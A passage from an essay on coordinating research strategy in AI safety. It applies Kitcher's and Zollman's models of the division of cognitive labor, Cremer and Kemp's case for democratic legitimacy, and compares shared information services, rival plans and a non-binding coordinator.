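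Work on treaties, enforcement and deployment gets much less feedback. A government may negotiate one major agreement on AI in a decade, and a flaw in its design may become obvious only when somebody breaks the agreement. Unlike a helper in the jigsaw, who sees at once whether a piece fits, a policy researcher may never find out whether their contribution was right.

Polanyi's chain of overlapping judgement is also weaker here. Someone who can assess a method for interpreting AI models may know nothing about verifying a treaty, and few people know both AI and biosecurity well enough to compare grants in them. Polanyi thought it didn't matter whether research money came from one source or many, provided it followed scientific opinion. In AI safety, a large funder helps form that opinion, since researchers have reason to work on what it seems likely to support. A field with one dominant donor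 therefore doesn't fit Polanyi's description of scientific authority as something scientists hold over one another, with nobody above them.

### Spreading people across approaches

Even in research, people who each judge the evidence well can collectively make a bad choice. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discusses the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials were supposed to release. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. The forum post *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* quotes his thought experiment, in which the evidence comes to slightly favour Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory on an April day in 1787. If every chemist is rational and hears the news promptly, they all switch within a short time, and nobody is left to work on the old theory in case it was right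 after all. The community would have done better to keep some chemists working on each theory.

The difference can be large. Suppose ten workers can choose between two independent approaches to a problem, and one success is enough. With n workers, the first approach succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first is twice as likely to succeed as the second with the same number of workers, but each extra worker on either approach adds half as much to its chance of success as the one before.

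| Workers on the first approach | Workers on the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 65.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 68.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 70.3% |

If all ten people choose the more promising approach, they have about a 60% chance of success. Moving three to the less promising one raises the chance to 70%, and moving a fourth raises it slightly further. So a coordinator may do the most good by persuading some people to work on an approach they all consider less promising.

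#### Doing it without a planner

Kitcher also considered what scientists would do for selfish reasons. Suppose success on either approach brings a prize, which the people working on it share equally. With seven workers on the first approach and three on the second, each person on the first can expect 8.5% of a prize and each on the second about 8.8%. Anyone who switched would get less, because the prize for the approach they joined would be split among more people. Selfish scientists would therefore settle on a split of seven to three, which gives a result within half a percentage point of the best possible.

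Ten altruists with an accurate count of how many people are working on each approach would reach the best split without instructions, since each would go where one more person helps most. The result is worst when each person picks the best approach without considering what the others have chosen.

These results depend on how quickly the benefit of extra workers shrinks. If the 0.5 in both formulas were 0.9, so that each extra worker added 90% as much as the one before, all ten should work on the first approach. That would give a 39% chance of success, compared with 37% for a split of seven to three. Nobody knows which case is closer to AI safety. The results also depend on the approaches succeeding or failing independently. Two methods that both rely on an AI model reporting its own reasoning honestly may fail together, so dividing people between them would give much less protection than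 the example suggests.

Later researchers have questioned how well an invisible hand divides scientists among projects. Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens assumed in their models that scientists know how many people work on each project and how likely it is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argued that slightly weaker assumptions change the models' behaviour considerably. According to the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, they concluded that the models cannot support the claim that competition to be first divides scientists in the best way. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. In AI safety, such institutions would include funders and training programmes, which can reserve places for people who want to work on an unfashionable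 approach.

### How much researchers should communicate

Sharing information can spread mistakes, even though it seems an obvious remedy for uncoordinated work. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 and in later work, using a model of scientists who choose between two treatments. They know how well the established treatment works, but are unsure about a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment they believe is better, shares the results with their contacts and updates their beliefs.

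A new treatment may do badly at first through bad luck. If every scientist sees these results, they may all give it up, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If scientists have only a few contacts, some will not hear the bad news immediately and will keep testing the treatment. In Zollman's model, groups with fewer connections settled on the better treatment more often but took longer. *Diversity and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2013) reviews several models, including Zollman's and Kitcher's.

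In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how much this result depends on the model's settings. They found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and a very small difference between the treatments. In easier cases, well-connected groups were about as reliable and reached an answer faster. The researchers warned against basing general advice for real communities on the original result.

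Strategy for existential risk resembles the hard cases, since few people work on it and evidence arrives slowly. But Zollman's scientists have no deadline, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait for the slower network to settle. His result is also a poor defence of private strategy documents, because the people who share them may talk constantly to one another but hear little from outside, and could easily all adopt the same mistake. A better application would be for two teams to write plans separately, then publish and compare them.

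### Who has the right to choose the goal

A central plan could be accurate and still lack legitimacy. Cremer and Kemp (2021) worked at FHI and CSER, two of the field's main institutes, when they first circulated their criticism of what they called the techno-utopian approach to studying existential risk. This approach combines the hope that humans will develop into something better, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. In the version published as a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that few people hold all three views. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes maximising total wellbeing.

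Somebody has to choose the end point of a central plan. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. Many people would be happy with that future. Two planners who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a success.

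They consider the objection that they are criticising scholars, who don't make decisions for anyone. They answer that the field's scholars deliberately seek influence and have gained it, for instance by advising the British government. They also describe the field as elitist, because its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

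#### The case for citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of citizens to approve them. They argue that excluding some people's views needs a compelling justification, because the future of humanity concerns everyone. They also argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and that citizens would block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future civilisation.

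The claim about better decisions is based partly on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. Everyone in the model agrees on what counts as a better solution, unlike people who disagree about whether to build superintelligence. The result is therefore more useful for questions of fact, such as how likely a safeguard is to fail, than for choosing the goal.

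The evidence that democracy limits harm is better, though most of it concerns national governments. Cremer and Kemp cite research that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. Elections give citizens power over those governments, but an assembly that advises researchers has no comparable power over the researchers. Cremer and Kemp also note that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Some people complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If they are right, requiring public approval may sometimes block useful measures as well as dangerous ones.

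Their fear of extreme measures applies especially to central plans. They describe governments using emergencies to expand their powers and then keeping them, and argue that the threat of extinction is a perfect excuse for this. A plan presented as humanity's only chance could encourage people to accept surveillance or secrecy they would otherwise reject. But having no plan doesn't make the field democratic. Funders and AI companies still make choices that affect the public, and outsiders may find it harder to challenge those choices if nobody has written down the reasons for them.

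#### Elected representatives

In 2026 a LessWrong reader suggested an AI safety parliament, a more modest form of democracy because it would represent people in the field rather than the public. Software would produce ten ways of sorting people's views into about five groups, and members would discuss which of the ten was most reasonable.

That choice could decide who wins. Suppose 800 people want to align advanced AI and 200 want to halt it, and every group gets one seat. If the software divides the first camp by research method, it might produce four alignment groups and one group that wants a halt, which would give the 200 people 20% of the seats. If it divides people by the laws they favour, it might produce three alignment groups and two that want a halt, which would give the same 200 people 40%. Giving seats in proportion to numbers would solve this, but the field has no membership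 list, so somebody would still have to decide who can vote.

Any such body would also have to manage the disagreement between people who want to halt AI and people who want to align it, who would give a talented engineer opposite advice about joining an AI company. Riggs thought one plan could include both aims, because a campaign for a pause could give the rest of the work more time. That plan would suit people who see a pause as a way to finish the research, but not those who think safety research at AI companies helps the companies to continue, or those who think a pause would let less careful developers take the lead.

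A common leader would have to avoid this dispute, so each camp could instead choose its own leaders. These leaders would negotiate joint projects, as parties in a coalition do, and outsiders would at least know whom each leader spoke for.

### Options short of a central plan

A field can get some of the benefits of planning without adopting a single plan. The next table compares how three options would affect the four problems that a lack of strategy can cause.

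| Problem | Shared information service | Several rival plans | Coordinator without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Shows them but assigns nobody | Different planners may notice different gaps | Can ask someone to fill them |
| Duplicated work | Helps people avoid it | Duplicates the planning itself | Can introduce the groups involved |
| Everyone making the same bet | Shows how many people are on each approach | Offers alternatives | Can ask funders to support alternatives |
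| Harmful action by one group | Little effect | Little effect | Can organise a discussion first, but can't stop anyone |

#### Shared information services

MacAskill was most enthusiastic about services that anyone could offer to the whole movement. His model was academic philosophy, where nobody is in charge and individuals have built much of what everyone uses. David Bourget and David Chalmers, for example, created a job board, a calendar of events and an index of philosophical work with surveys of philosophers' views. He wanted something similar for EA, such as a guide to all its projects and how they relate. He also thought agreed definitions would be useful, especially in AI safety.

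In the example of the ten workers, the altruists needed only an accurate count to reach the best split. A count of people by research approach would probably be the most valuable part of such a service for AI safety. It would have to be more detailed than a directory of organisations, since one organisation may work on several approaches.

A service can gain authority in a field without anyone granting it. The philosopher Brian Leiter single-handedly created a ranking of graduate programmes that became very influential in the profession. A list of neglected AI safety projects could become similarly influential if funders began using it to decide what to fund. Whoever ran the list would then be making strategy for the field, so they should explain how they decide what counts as neglected.

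#### Several rival plans

Rival plans protect best against shared error when their writers think independently. Suppose each of three teams has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in the prevailing strategy. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If all three consult the same people and start from the same assumptions, that chance could be barely above 50%. A funder that wanted real alternatives would therefore do better to pay one team from arms control and another from public health than three from the same office.

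Under Riggs's rule, the best plan stands until somebody improves on it. This would give newcomers a clear place to start, but most people might stop working on the other plans. In Kitcher's terms, the field could use the contest between plans to decide how many people should work on each, while keeping some people on the plans that lost.

#### A coordinator without authority

A coordinator is more useful for work that several organisations have to do together. It could resemble the backbone organisations of local social programmes, and groups would be free to decline its requests. For instance, it could ask ten groups what they would do after a serious AI accident, find that nine expect somebody else to brief legislators, and persuade one of those nine to prepare to do it.

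The role of coordinator would suit someone who is trusted by both main camps and neither gives grants nor competes for them. Although MacAskill leaned against centralisation, he said he would be interested to see a willing leader at CEA or Open Philanthropy try it in some areas, provided they could build enough legitimacy. A coordinator could start with a single shared task and a fixed term, so that organisations could judge whether the coordinator had helped before assigning more work.
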